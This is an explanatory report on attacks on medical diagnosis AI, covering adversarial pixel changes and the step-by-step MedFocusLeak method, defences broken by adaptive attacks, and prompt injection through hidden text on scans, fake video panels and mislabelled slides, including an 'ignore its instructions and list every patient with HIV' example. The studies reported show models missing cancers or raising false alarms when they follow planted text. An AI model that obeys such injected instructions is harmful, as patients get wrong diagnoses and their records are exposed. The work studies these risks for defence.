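# Security and bias risks in medical diagnosis AI: manipulated diagnoses, leaked patient records and errors repeated across a population

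## What does a diagnostic AI system do, and where can it fail?

A diagnostic model is a program trained to take a scan, slide, signal or record and return a finding or a probability of disease. Some outline a suspected bleed on a head scan. Others estimate the probability of cancer from a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Most established diagnostic models work on images and do a single task. Doctors and patients now also put medical questions to language models and to vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Companies often build these newer products on a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks or products.

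The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive, and a count of products does not show how many hospitals use them. The count is also a poor guide to benefit, because almost all the devices (1,553) came through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on the devices cleared by December 2025 and found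 evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital for only three.

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, according to Mesko, and in August 2026 the FDA was still asking for views on how to regulate devices that do. People use general chatbots for diagnosis anyway. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for health. Of all adults surveyed, 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results. In a poll a few months earlier by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 13% of the public said they had uploaded personal medical information to a chatbot. *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (Axios, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people worldwide use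 ChatGPT for this each day.

### The path of a mammogram

*Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020) describes the route a scan takes through a model hospital imaging network, built in a laboratory for the US standards institute NIST. When a woman goes for breast screening, for example, a clerk registers her, a clinician orders the examination and a scheduling system books the machine. A technologist takes the image, checks it, perhaps adds a first annotation and sends it to the picture archive, the central store that nearly every hospital keeps for its scans. A radiologist then opens the image at a workstation and writes a report.

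A diagnostic model usually runs alongside the image archive. It receives a copy of each new mammogram, computes a score and sends it back, often with a suspicious region marked. Different people can access the data at each stage.

| Stage | What happens to the data | Who can touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Order and booking | Staff enter the patient's identity, history and requested examination | Clerks, clinicians, administrators of the record system |
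| Scanner | The machine produces the image and a technologist checks it | Technologists, equipment engineers, the manufacturer's remote support staff |
| Archive | The hospital stores the image beside older ones, some of them sent in by outside clinics | Hospital IT staff, the archive's vendor, the cloud storage provider, the outside clinics |
| Model | The program turns the image into a score | The model's vendor, the cloud company that runs it |
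| Reading and report | A radiologist interprets the image and files a report | Radiologists on site, teleradiologists who read from elsewhere |

The table leaves out the suppliers of training data because they never handle this woman's scan. Months or years earlier, they sold or donated the images the developer used to build the model, and any flaws in those images can still affect her result.

Cawthra and colleagues judge that a hospital without countermeasures is highly likely to face insider abuse and stolen login details, and moderately likely to have data distorted in transit. They assume that medical devices will have flaws and that fixes may not arrive in time. They also warn that a clinician may not notice an altered image and may misread it. The images travel in DICOM, a standard format designed before cybersecurity was much of a concern.

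The radiologist who makes the final reading is the main check on every earlier step, but breast screening is starting to remove that check for some scans. European screening programmes read every mammogram twice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara obtained European clearance in September 2026 for a model that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist still reads all other examinations. Vara says that around 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, so the share of women whose scan no doctor sees could become large. Constantin also points out that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use.

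### Training, scores and thresholds

A model computes its score using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, developers gather past mammograms with known outcomes. The program scores an image, a formula called a loss function measures how far the score is from the true answer, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers often save effort by starting with parameters that someone else has trained on other images. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers who use such a pre-trained model to state which dataset it was trained on and how they obtained the model.

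The developers then test the trained model on data from patients who were not included in training. Usually they freeze the parameters and ship the same file to every customer. From then on, the model only calculates a score from the pixel values it is given.

To turn the model's score into a decision, the manufacturer or the clinic must choose a threshold, such as 0.3, above which the system flags the scan for follow-up. Two measures describe how accurate the system is at that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags; the rest are false negatives. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag.

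Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 600 of them have cancer, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| No cancer | 4,970 | 94,430 | 99,400 |
| Total | 5,510 | 94,490 | 100,000 |

Although both percentages look high, fewer than one in ten of the flagged women has cancer, because healthy women outnumber those with cancer by more than 160 to 1. Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The model is right about 95% of the time, but a program that cleared every woman would be right 99.4% of the time and would find no cancer.

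Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 90%, the model would miss 30 cancers instead of 60 and raise 9,940 false alarms instead of 4,970. Whether detecting 30 more cancers justifies frightening 4,970 more women and calling them back for follow-up appointments is a medical and political judgement.

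To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the diagnostic AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. If we repeatedly drew one woman at random from the 600 with cancer and one from the 99,400 without, the AUC would be the share of draws in which the woman with cancer had the higher score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

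All these figures describe the model alone. A radiologist who sees the score can overrule it or make a mistake by following it. The FDA draft therefore distinguishes tests of the model by itself from reader studies, which compare doctors working with and without the device. For imaging software that assists a doctor, reader studies are typically the main evidence.

### Altered answers, leaked data, uneven errors

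An altered answer is a wrong output that somebody caused on purpose. The attacker may change the pixels of a scan, hide instructions in text that a language model reads, or corrupt the training data. In the screening example, an attack could turn one of the 540 detected cancers into a miss. A model with 90% sensitivity already misses about 60 cancers in each 100,000 women, and that number would typically vary by about seven from one batch of women to the next by chance alone, so a handful of deliberate misses would not stand out in the totals.

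A diagnostic model can also leak data about the patients whose records it was trained on. Training computes the model's parameters from those records, and traces of the records can survive in the parameters. Someone who has the model, or can only query it, may be able to tell whether a given woman's scan was in the training set, or may recover part of an image or a note. If every patient in that set had cancer, knowing that she was in it reveals her diagnosis. The 100,000 women in the screening programme face this risk only if the developer later trains on their scans too.

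A model's errors can also fall unevenly across groups of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 600 women with cancer belong to a group whose tumours the model detects only 70% of the time, and that it detects 94% in the other 500. It misses 30 women in each group. It still finds 540 cancers, for a sensitivity of 90%, but a woman in the smaller group is five times as likely to have her cancer missed. The FDA draft warns that when a manufacturer evaluates only the whole population, acceptable results in some subgroups can mask worse ones in others. Every customer runs the same file, so women in the smaller group are more likely to have their cancers missed at every clinic that bought it.

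### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

How much concern an attack deserves depends on who could carry it out. Security researchers describe a potential attacker's goal, knowledge and access in a threat model.

The most likely motive for attacking a medical AI system is money. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) describe how providers could push diagnoses towards unnecessary referrals and treatment, and how companies could bias a clinical trial by making scans show the desired effect. They cite an estimate that fraud and error together cost about 6% of world health spending, with no separate figure for fraud. A 2019 article in *Science* by researchers at Harvard and MIT had already singled out health insurance as an area where such attacks might move from theory to practice. Harvard's Berkman Klein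 Center, where two of them worked, acknowledged in its summary of the article that manipulated inputs had not yet had a significant impact in the real world.

Attacks fall into two broad types, depending on whether the attacker uses the model's internal parameters (white-box) or not (black-box). Bortsova and colleagues consider the black-box case more realistic for medical imaging. In that case, the attacker trains a stand-in model on similar data, finds a manipulation that fools it, and tries the same manipulation on the real target.

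An insider already has access, but an outsider needs a breach or someone's carelessness. Bortsova and colleagues report that an investigation found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Copying images violates patients' privacy and also helps an attacker train a stand-in model. Changing a patient's scan before the diagnosis is harder, because the attacker must be able to write to the archive or intercept the file on its way there.

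Attackers differ in what they know and control, and securing a hospital's archive would not stop either of the two described here. The first owns a clinic that earns money from each biopsy, and he wants a healthy woman's mammogram to score above the threshold. He knows little about the product beyond its name, but he controls the image until it leaves his building. The second is an insurer that wants to know whether an applicant's data was in a cancer dataset. It has no access to any hospital, but it has downloaded a published model with its parameters.

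### Why bias belongs with security

Bias usually has no attacker, so a threat model does not cover most of it. Nobody in the example intended to miss tumours in the smaller group, and the FDA draft explains how such a gap can arise by accident. Data from different groups of patients tend to come from different sites, and if one group had more of the disease in the training data, the model may use a marker of that group as a stand-in for the disease. This is hard to find in a complex model because people may not be able to interpret the features behind a score.

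A National Law Review article on the FDA draft, however, lists bias that someone deliberately introduces by manipulating the training data among the cyber threats to AI-enabled devices. From the outside, this bias could look just like the accidental kind.

That overlap is one reason to treat the subjects together. Unrepresentative scans and sabotaged scans both harm a model through its training, and the scans that skew its errors are also patient records it may leak. According to the summary in Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the cybersecurity section of the FDA draft also groups these risks, listing data poisoning, evasion, model theft and data leakage with overfitting, bias and performance drift (a change in how well a model works as patients or equipment change).

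The other reason is that a vendor may ship the same model to hundreds of clinics, so any fault in its parameters, planted or accidental, reaches all of them. The FDA draft adds that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a process is highly automated and involves few people. A screening programme that lets software close the normal cases fits that description.

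## How can an invisible change to a scan reverse a tumour classification?

A diagnostic model calculates its score from a scan's pixel values, so anyone who can change the pixels can change the score. An adversarial example is an input with slight changes calculated to make the model give a wrong answer. The changes can be so faint that a radiologist comparing the original and altered scans sees no difference, while the model classifies one as cancerous and the other as healthy.

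### Training in reverse

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, or error, on a fixed set of images. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts an image to increase the loss. Both use a gradient, which for the attacker has one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

The simplest attack takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

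Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by ε.

A model simple enough to check by hand shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability that the scan shows a tumour. The image is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, or 50,176 pixels in total. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average size of 0.01. A scan with a tumour scores +1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

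To increase the loss on this scan, the attacker has to lower the score. That means darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. With ε = 0.005, each pixel changes by little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and lowers the score by only 0.00005 on average. But all the changes push in the same direction:

50,176 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 2.5

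The score falls from +1.5 to about −1.0, and the probability from 0.82 to 0.27. Even a clinic that flagged every scan with a probability above 0.3 would miss this tumour.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each pixel were randomly raised or lowered by 0.005, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01. Bortsova and colleagues confirmed this on real models by shuffling the pixels of their attack patterns. On lymph node slides, the attack cut the diagnostic AUC from 0.87 to 0.56, while the shuffled pattern left it at 0.87.

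Real diagnostic models are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the image changes, and the initial direction may be wrong by the end of one large step. Projected gradient descent, the most common attack in the medical literature, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the procedure sets the pixel to the nearest value within that limit.

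### Attacking a model through a stand-in

All of this requires the model's parameters. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker can often buy a medical AI product and extract the model from it. One extraction could be enough to attack every customer running the same model file.

An attacker who can't get the target model's parameters has to calculate the changes on a stand-in model. Models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between healthy and diseased images, so a change that pushes a scan across the stand-in's boundary will often push it across the target's too.

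Bortsova and colleagues measured what this depends on. They trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in lymph node slides. They let each pixel change by at most 1% of the brightness range, the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. Some models started from random parameters and others from parameters trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs.

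| Target and stand-in | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
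| Random start, same architecture, different training patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random start, different architecture, different training patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The figures are diagnostic AUCs, so a value below 0.5 means the model now tends to score healthy patients above diseased ones. The 0.00 for retina photographs means it scored every healthy patient above every diseased one, although the attacker never touched the target model's parameters.

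Pre-training helped these attacks transfer most on retina photographs, where it also improved the models most. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models resemble each other because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. On the lymph node slides, pre-training did not improve accuracy and made these attacks transfer less well. Attacks were also weaker when the stand-in was trained on different patients from the target model, and weaker still when it was trained on fewer patients. Halving the stand-in's separate training set raised the target's AUC under attack on retina photographs from 0.56 to 0.75.

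They recommend that developers of security-critical systems rely less on popular architectures, pre-training and public data, and disclose less about the design. But giving up pre-training on the retina photographs would have cut the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 even without an attack. In pathology, many developers now do the opposite and build on the same few foundation models.

### Early tests on scans and slides

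In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) attacked three cancer classifiers with full access to the models' parameters. They used 2,600 lung nodules on CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI, and held back a third of each dataset for testing. Before the attack, the models classified roughly 75%, 76% and 86% of the images correctly. Projected gradient descent at ε = 0.002 reduced accuracy to 27%, 28% and 24%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, because the datasets contained equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers. At ε = 0.004, the MRI model's accuracy fell to 6%.

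The same attack at 0.002 lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points in a model that sorted small pictures of everyday objects. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* repeats one explanation for the difference from earlier work, that medical images are highly standardised and their foreground and background look alike. Joel and colleagues also found that the images that were easiest to flip were often ones the model was more likely to misclassify even without an attack. When they removed the fifth that were easiest to flip, accuracy on the remaining unaltered images rose by four to six percentage points.

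On pathology slides, even smaller changes were enough. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained models on slides from 897 patients to tell three types of kidney cancer apart, and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. They compared a convolutional network, the older standard design, which builds up its answer from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and learns how they relate. Before the attack, both had an AUC of about 0.96. At an attack strength of ε = 0.0015, the convolutional network's AUC fell to 0.43 and the transformer's only to 0.83. In a blinded test, observers began to notice the noise on images attacked through the convolutional network at around ε = 0.19, more than a hundred times that strength.

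In a second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, the convolutional network's score fell from 0.78 to 0.00. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on vision transformers because they offer inherent protection.

### Attacks on newer models in 2026

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, tested seven pathology foundation models, all of them vision transformers. They used one of the models, UNI2-h, and 900 small images of bowel tissue to calculate a single noise pattern in about 13 minutes. When they added the pattern to images that had not been used to calculate it, UNI2-h's accuracy at naming the tissue fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the roughly 11% expected from guessing among nine tissue types. The same pattern also reduced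 the accuracy of models that had not been used to make it, with Virchow2 falling from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%.

The two attacks differed greatly in strength, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the 2022 one. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20 brightness levels, about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about fifty times the strongest of the faint attacks in the kidney study. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried ε = 0.1, projected gradient descent succeeded on 61% of images with the transformer and 64% with the convolutional network. Vision transformers seem to be harder to fool with small changes but still vulnerable to larger ones.

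The universal pattern has limits too. It scrambles the model's internal description of the tissue but does not steer the model towards an answer the attacker chooses. Its effect on actual diagnoses was also weaker than its effect on that description. Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers questions about whole slides, with a pattern tuned to the model's image-reading part. The pattern lowered overall accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell more, from 79.3% to 60.6%, on the question of whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors, which affects breast cancer treatment.

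An attack published in April 2026 does aim for a particular false diagnosis. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, wanted to mislead vision-language models without touching the part of the image that a doctor would examine. Their method, MedFocusLeak, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a wrong but plausible diagnosis for the scan.
2. The attack places this text on a blank picture and refines the two together to produce a target.
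3. A separate program outlines the medically important region, and the attack picks the ten largest square patches of background outside it.
4. Over 300 rounds, the attack adjusts only those patches, by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, until four publicly available image encoders (programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content) treat the scan as similar to the target. A second term in the loss draws the model's attention away from the lesion and towards the background.

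The invisible change does not alter the tumour's pixels. In one example, a model reported a possible brain tumour on an MRI scan, then described the altered scan as completely normal. In another, the diagnosis changed from a possible pigmented skin lesion to malignant melanoma.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the attack, MedFocusLeak, on 1,000 images and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025 whose parameters are secret. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how misleading the answer is, as judged by another language model, with how closely the altered image resembles the original. MedFocusLeak scored 0.67 on the open model InternVL and about 0.41 on both GPT-5 and Gemini. An older attack designed for everyday photographs scored 0.33 on GPT-5. These scores are not the share of diagnoses reversed, and an AI judge is a weak substitute for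 a panel of radiologists. In a more direct test, which involved classifying 100 chest X-rays, the attack made one specialised medical model answer wrongly more than 90% of the time.

It is also unclear how invisible these changes are. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated the images 3.5 on average for preserved quality, against 3.1 and 1.5 for two earlier attacks, but these scores do not show that a radiologist would notice nothing. Tightening the limit from 16 brightness levels to 4 kept the images closer to the originals, but lowered the judge's rating of how badly the answers misled from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini. The method is also less suited to images with little background, such as pathology slides.

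### Which defences hold?

The most direct defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model while they train it and add the altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data. Joel and colleagues did this with half of each batch of images. Under the ε = 0.002 attack, accuracy rose from 27% to 68% on CT, from 28% to 63% on mammograms and from 24% to 87% on MRI. Only the MRI model returned to about its original accuracy. The protection weakened as the changes to the images grew larger.

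In the kidney cancer task, adversarial training lowered the convolutional network's AUC on untouched slides only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.954, and raised its AUC under the strongest of the faint attacks from 0.429 to 0.932. The stomach cancer model's AUC fell further on untouched slides, from 0.782 to 0.754, and still dropped to 0.595 under attack. The weaker performance on untouched slides affects every patient, even if nobody ever attacks the model. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues add that developers need to know precisely which type of attack to train against.

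Cleaning the image first is an easier defence. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, standard cleaning methods cut the judge's rating of how misleading the answers were from 0.75 to about 0.51 on one model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on another. Wang and colleagues found that blurring the slides largely cancelled their noise pattern, but it also removed fine detail that pathologists need. The attack worked again when the researchers recalculated the pattern with the blur included. Another defence adds trained components to each foundation model. In one case, this made the attack more effective, lowering Prov-GigaPath's accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 10.0%.

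Other defenders leave the model unchanged and try to detect altered images. Wang and colleagues trained a small network that detected 99.7% of the images carrying the kind of pattern they studied and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. At that rate, 100,000 untouched images would produce about 1,300 false alarms, so nearly every alarm would be false unless attacks were common.

An attacker who knows about the detector is harder to stop. Levy and colleagues rebuilt five published defences for medical images and attacked each, first with the original method and then with one that took the defence into account.

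| Defence | Images | Accuracy, no attack | Original attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity inside the model | Chest X-rays | 95% | 90% | 4% |
| Several models averaged, with adversarial training | Lung CT | 85% | 80% | 0% |
| Built-in noise removal | Chest X-rays | 86% | 43% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist small changes | Chest X-rays | 85% | 50% | 23% |
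| Adversarial training plus a detector for each diagnosis | Chest X-rays | 80% | 45% | 19% |

The detector in the first row assumes that adversarial examples produce abnormal activity in the model's last hidden layer. Levy and colleagues added that activity to the loss, so each step pushed the image towards both the wrong diagnosis and normal-looking activity. To attack the averaged models, they calculated a change for each model and used the average. A defence tested only against attackers unaware of it has therefore not been tested thoroughly.

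Even without a defence, it is hard to say how robust a given model is. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 studies and found that each relied on a single chest X-ray dataset. They then attacked models trained on different datasets and measured how often the models still gave the correct finding. When they counted only the top answer, a model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health did best, at 15%, about ten times the worst model's rate. But when they counted the top three answers, a model trained on three datasets combined did best, at 36%.

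The choice of measure matters because one chest X-ray can show several diseases. An attack that swaps the first and second findings may not harm the patient if both are really there, but the error could be serious if the attack replaces them with a disease that almost never occurs alongside them. Attacks aimed at such unlikely combinations cut the combined model's top-three figure from 32% to 11%.

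Ghamizi and colleagues also found that allowing larger changes to the scans sometimes made the models look more robust. Allowing larger changes cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the procedure had probably failed to find it. A high robustness score may therefore only mean that the test used a weak attack.

### Would an attacker bother?

Sceptics accept that an invisible change can fool a model but doubt that anyone would attack a hospital this way. Someone who can alter a scan inside a hospital can also delete it, swap two patients' files, lock the archive for ransom or rewrite the report. They could also draw in a tumour that would fool the doctor too. Ghamizi and colleagues call access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic, and only five of the 16 studies they reviewed tested an attacker with less than full access. Bortsova and colleagues observed that when the attacker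 lacked the target model's parameters, changes became visible before they worked well, and concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack. All the experiments described here were run on stored research images, not in a working hospital.

Part of that argument is weaker than it looks, because Bortsova and colleagues based their remark about visibility on models that started from random parameters. Pre-training is common in medical imaging, and their pre-trained retina models failed completely at a setting the researchers judged visually subtle.

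Their main reply to the sceptics concerns insiders, who already handle the images and may gain from a false result. The clinic owner from the previous section, for example, wants a healthy woman's mammogram flagged. Altering a billing code would leave a record that doesn't match the scan. If the owner alters the image instead, an auditor who opens the file finds a real mammogram of the right patient and a score from an approved product. The result looks like one of the thousands of ordinary false alarms the model produces. Subtlety has little value to somebody who only wants to cause chaos, and the sceptics are probably right that such a person would choose a cruder method.

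Because the defences they tested failed, Levy and colleagues recommend protecting the image instead of the model. Hospitals can encrypt network traffic and keep the archive up to date. A scanner can also attach a digital signature, a code computed from the image with a secret key, which no longer matches if anyone changes a pixel afterwards. The DICOM format already has a field for this signature, and some scanners can fill it. The signature proves only that the file has not changed since signing, so it would not stop a clinic owner who could alter the image before then. It also would not stop tampering with glass slides, which Wang and colleagues describe as a possibility, because the scanner would photograph the pattern along with the tissue. A photo that a patient uploads to a chatbot will usually have no signature.

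The other safeguard is a radiologist who reads the scan independently. An adversarial example does not change the visible anatomy, so the radiologist can still see a tumour that the model has missed. This safeguard is lost when software closes a case without a radiologist, as Vara's European clearance now allows for clearly normal mammograms.

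## How can hidden text mislead models that read images and records?

To alter a scan's pixels as in the previous section, an attacker has to calculate which ones to brighten and which to darken. A vision-language model can read text in images, so an attacker can write an instruction instead. A line of dark grey text on the black border of a CT scan, with an instruction to report a healthy organ, may be enough. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads.

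### Why a model cannot tell data from instructions

A language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. When a doctor asks for a summary of a discharge letter, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the letter into one sequence. The model then generates its response from the whole sequence, one token at a time. In a vision-language model, an image encoder adds the scan to the same sequence, including any legible words on it.

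Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the model knows but does not say*. A database program can receive a command and a patient's name separately, so a command typed into the name field does nothing. A language model has no such separate input, so developers put special markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give their own instructions priority. The model then tends to obey the right text, but this is not guaranteed.

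Medical records make the problem harder because a useful model must take account of the recommendations in them, such as a letter saying that a patient must stop taking a blood thinner before surgery. An attacker can write a false recommendation in the same style, and a filter that searches for commands will miss it. Researchers often count such false statements as prompt injection too.

The attacker is sometimes the user. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of someone who tells a poorly secured hospital system to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and someone else has planted the text. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, note that hospitals receive many scans from outside practices, on discs or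 through servers with varying protection. A malicious browser extension could also change what a doctor sends to a model. Behrends, in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, reports that the radiology researcher Brendan Kelly warned about PDF files and especially DICOM headers, the text fields stored with each scan. Attackers could also plant text in referral letters, or in the guidelines and papers that some systems look up before they answer. An altered guideline could affect every patient whose case leads the system to look it up.

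A conventional mammogram classifier takes no written instructions, so these attacks mainly concern chatbots and vision-language models.

### Missed cancers on six kinds of image

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues collected images of 18 confirmed cancers, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, skin photographs, endoscopy images and microscope images of tissue. In mid-2024 they asked four models to describe the images, with and without an instruction to call the organ healthy. They put the instruction in the typed request, on the image, or on another image sent just before it. On the images, the text was large and clear, almost the same shade as the background, or tiny. A doctor judged whether each answer missed the cancer. The study included 594 attacks.

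| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

On GPT-4o and Reka Core, the faint and tiny text worked about as well as the large text. Faint text was less effective on the two Claude models, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it lowered the miss rate from 58% to 33%. The Claude models may have read the instruction without following it, or they may have been unable to read it. The study could not measure false alarms because every image showed a cancer, and 18 patients are too few for precise rates.

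### False readings in surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that cause false alarms as well as misses. They showed four models 100 short clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy and set eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a needle left in the abdomen. The attacks gave the models false information rather than instructions. In the text version, they added a false statement about the clip to the question. In the visual version, they placed a small panel in the corner of the video that imitated a detection system's status display and showed a wrong result.

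| Model | Accuracy, no attack | False statement in the question | Panel in the first frame only | Panel throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The bleeding test used ten clips with blood and ten without. A panel reporting no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the clips with blood from 1.00 to 0.77. A panel reporting bleeding lowered Gemini's accuracy on the clips without blood from 0.90 to 0.67. Qwen's accuracy on the clips without blood fell from 0.70 to 0.03, so it raised a false alarm almost every time. A missed bleed could delay treatment, and a false alarm could interrupt an operation unnecessarily.

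A surgeon watching the same screen might not notice the attack if the false text were disguised as an equipment readout. When the researchers tested this disguise, o4-mini-high's accuracy fell to 0.50, the same as with the plain panel, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 0.93.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Under attack, the errors began in these intermediate steps. o4-mini-high judged the quantity correctly 33% of the time, down from 73%, and its verdict was correct 37% of the time, also down from 73%. The researchers conclude that the false text changes how a model perceives the scene, not just its final answer. That is plausible, but a model can also write steps to fit a conclusion it has already reached. In either case, a doctor who checked the written reasoning would find support for the wrong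 answer. Asking for the steps made Qwen more accurate under attack (67% instead of 42%) and o4-mini-high less accurate (37% instead of 50%), although the comparison used only ten clips.

### Pen marks and misfiled records

If a false statement can mislead a model without instructing it, an honest mistake can too. Pathologists often write on glass slides to mark a suspicious area or note the number of cancerous lymph nodes. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues surveyed five German pathology institutions in 2024 for *A pen mark is all you need* and found pen marks on an average of 18% of slides. About two thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

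The researchers then gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o 42 slides with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The models had to name the stage of a bowel cancer, count cancerous lymph nodes or identify a mutation in a thyroid cancer. All three models answered every question wrongly when the label was wrong. When it was correct, the two Claude models were always right and GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. Accuracy at naming a cancer's origin also fell, from between 18% and 43% without a logo to between 0% and 9% when a slide of prostate cancer carried the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre, or the reverse.

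Relying on the label is often sensible, because a pathologist usually wrote it after examining the tissue. But a model that copies the label cannot catch a writing error or a swapped slide. Pen marks can also inflate test results, since a model can score well on marked slides by reading the handwriting.

Newer models have a similar weakness with written records. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal from the image and its clinical text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% and 17%. When they swapped the X-ray instead, accuracy fell only to 82%. Both models also scored 83% from the text alone, so the X-ray added almost nothing to their accuracy.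 A hospital could cause this error without any attacker by filing a report under the wrong patient.

### Dangerous advice, and how far newer models resist

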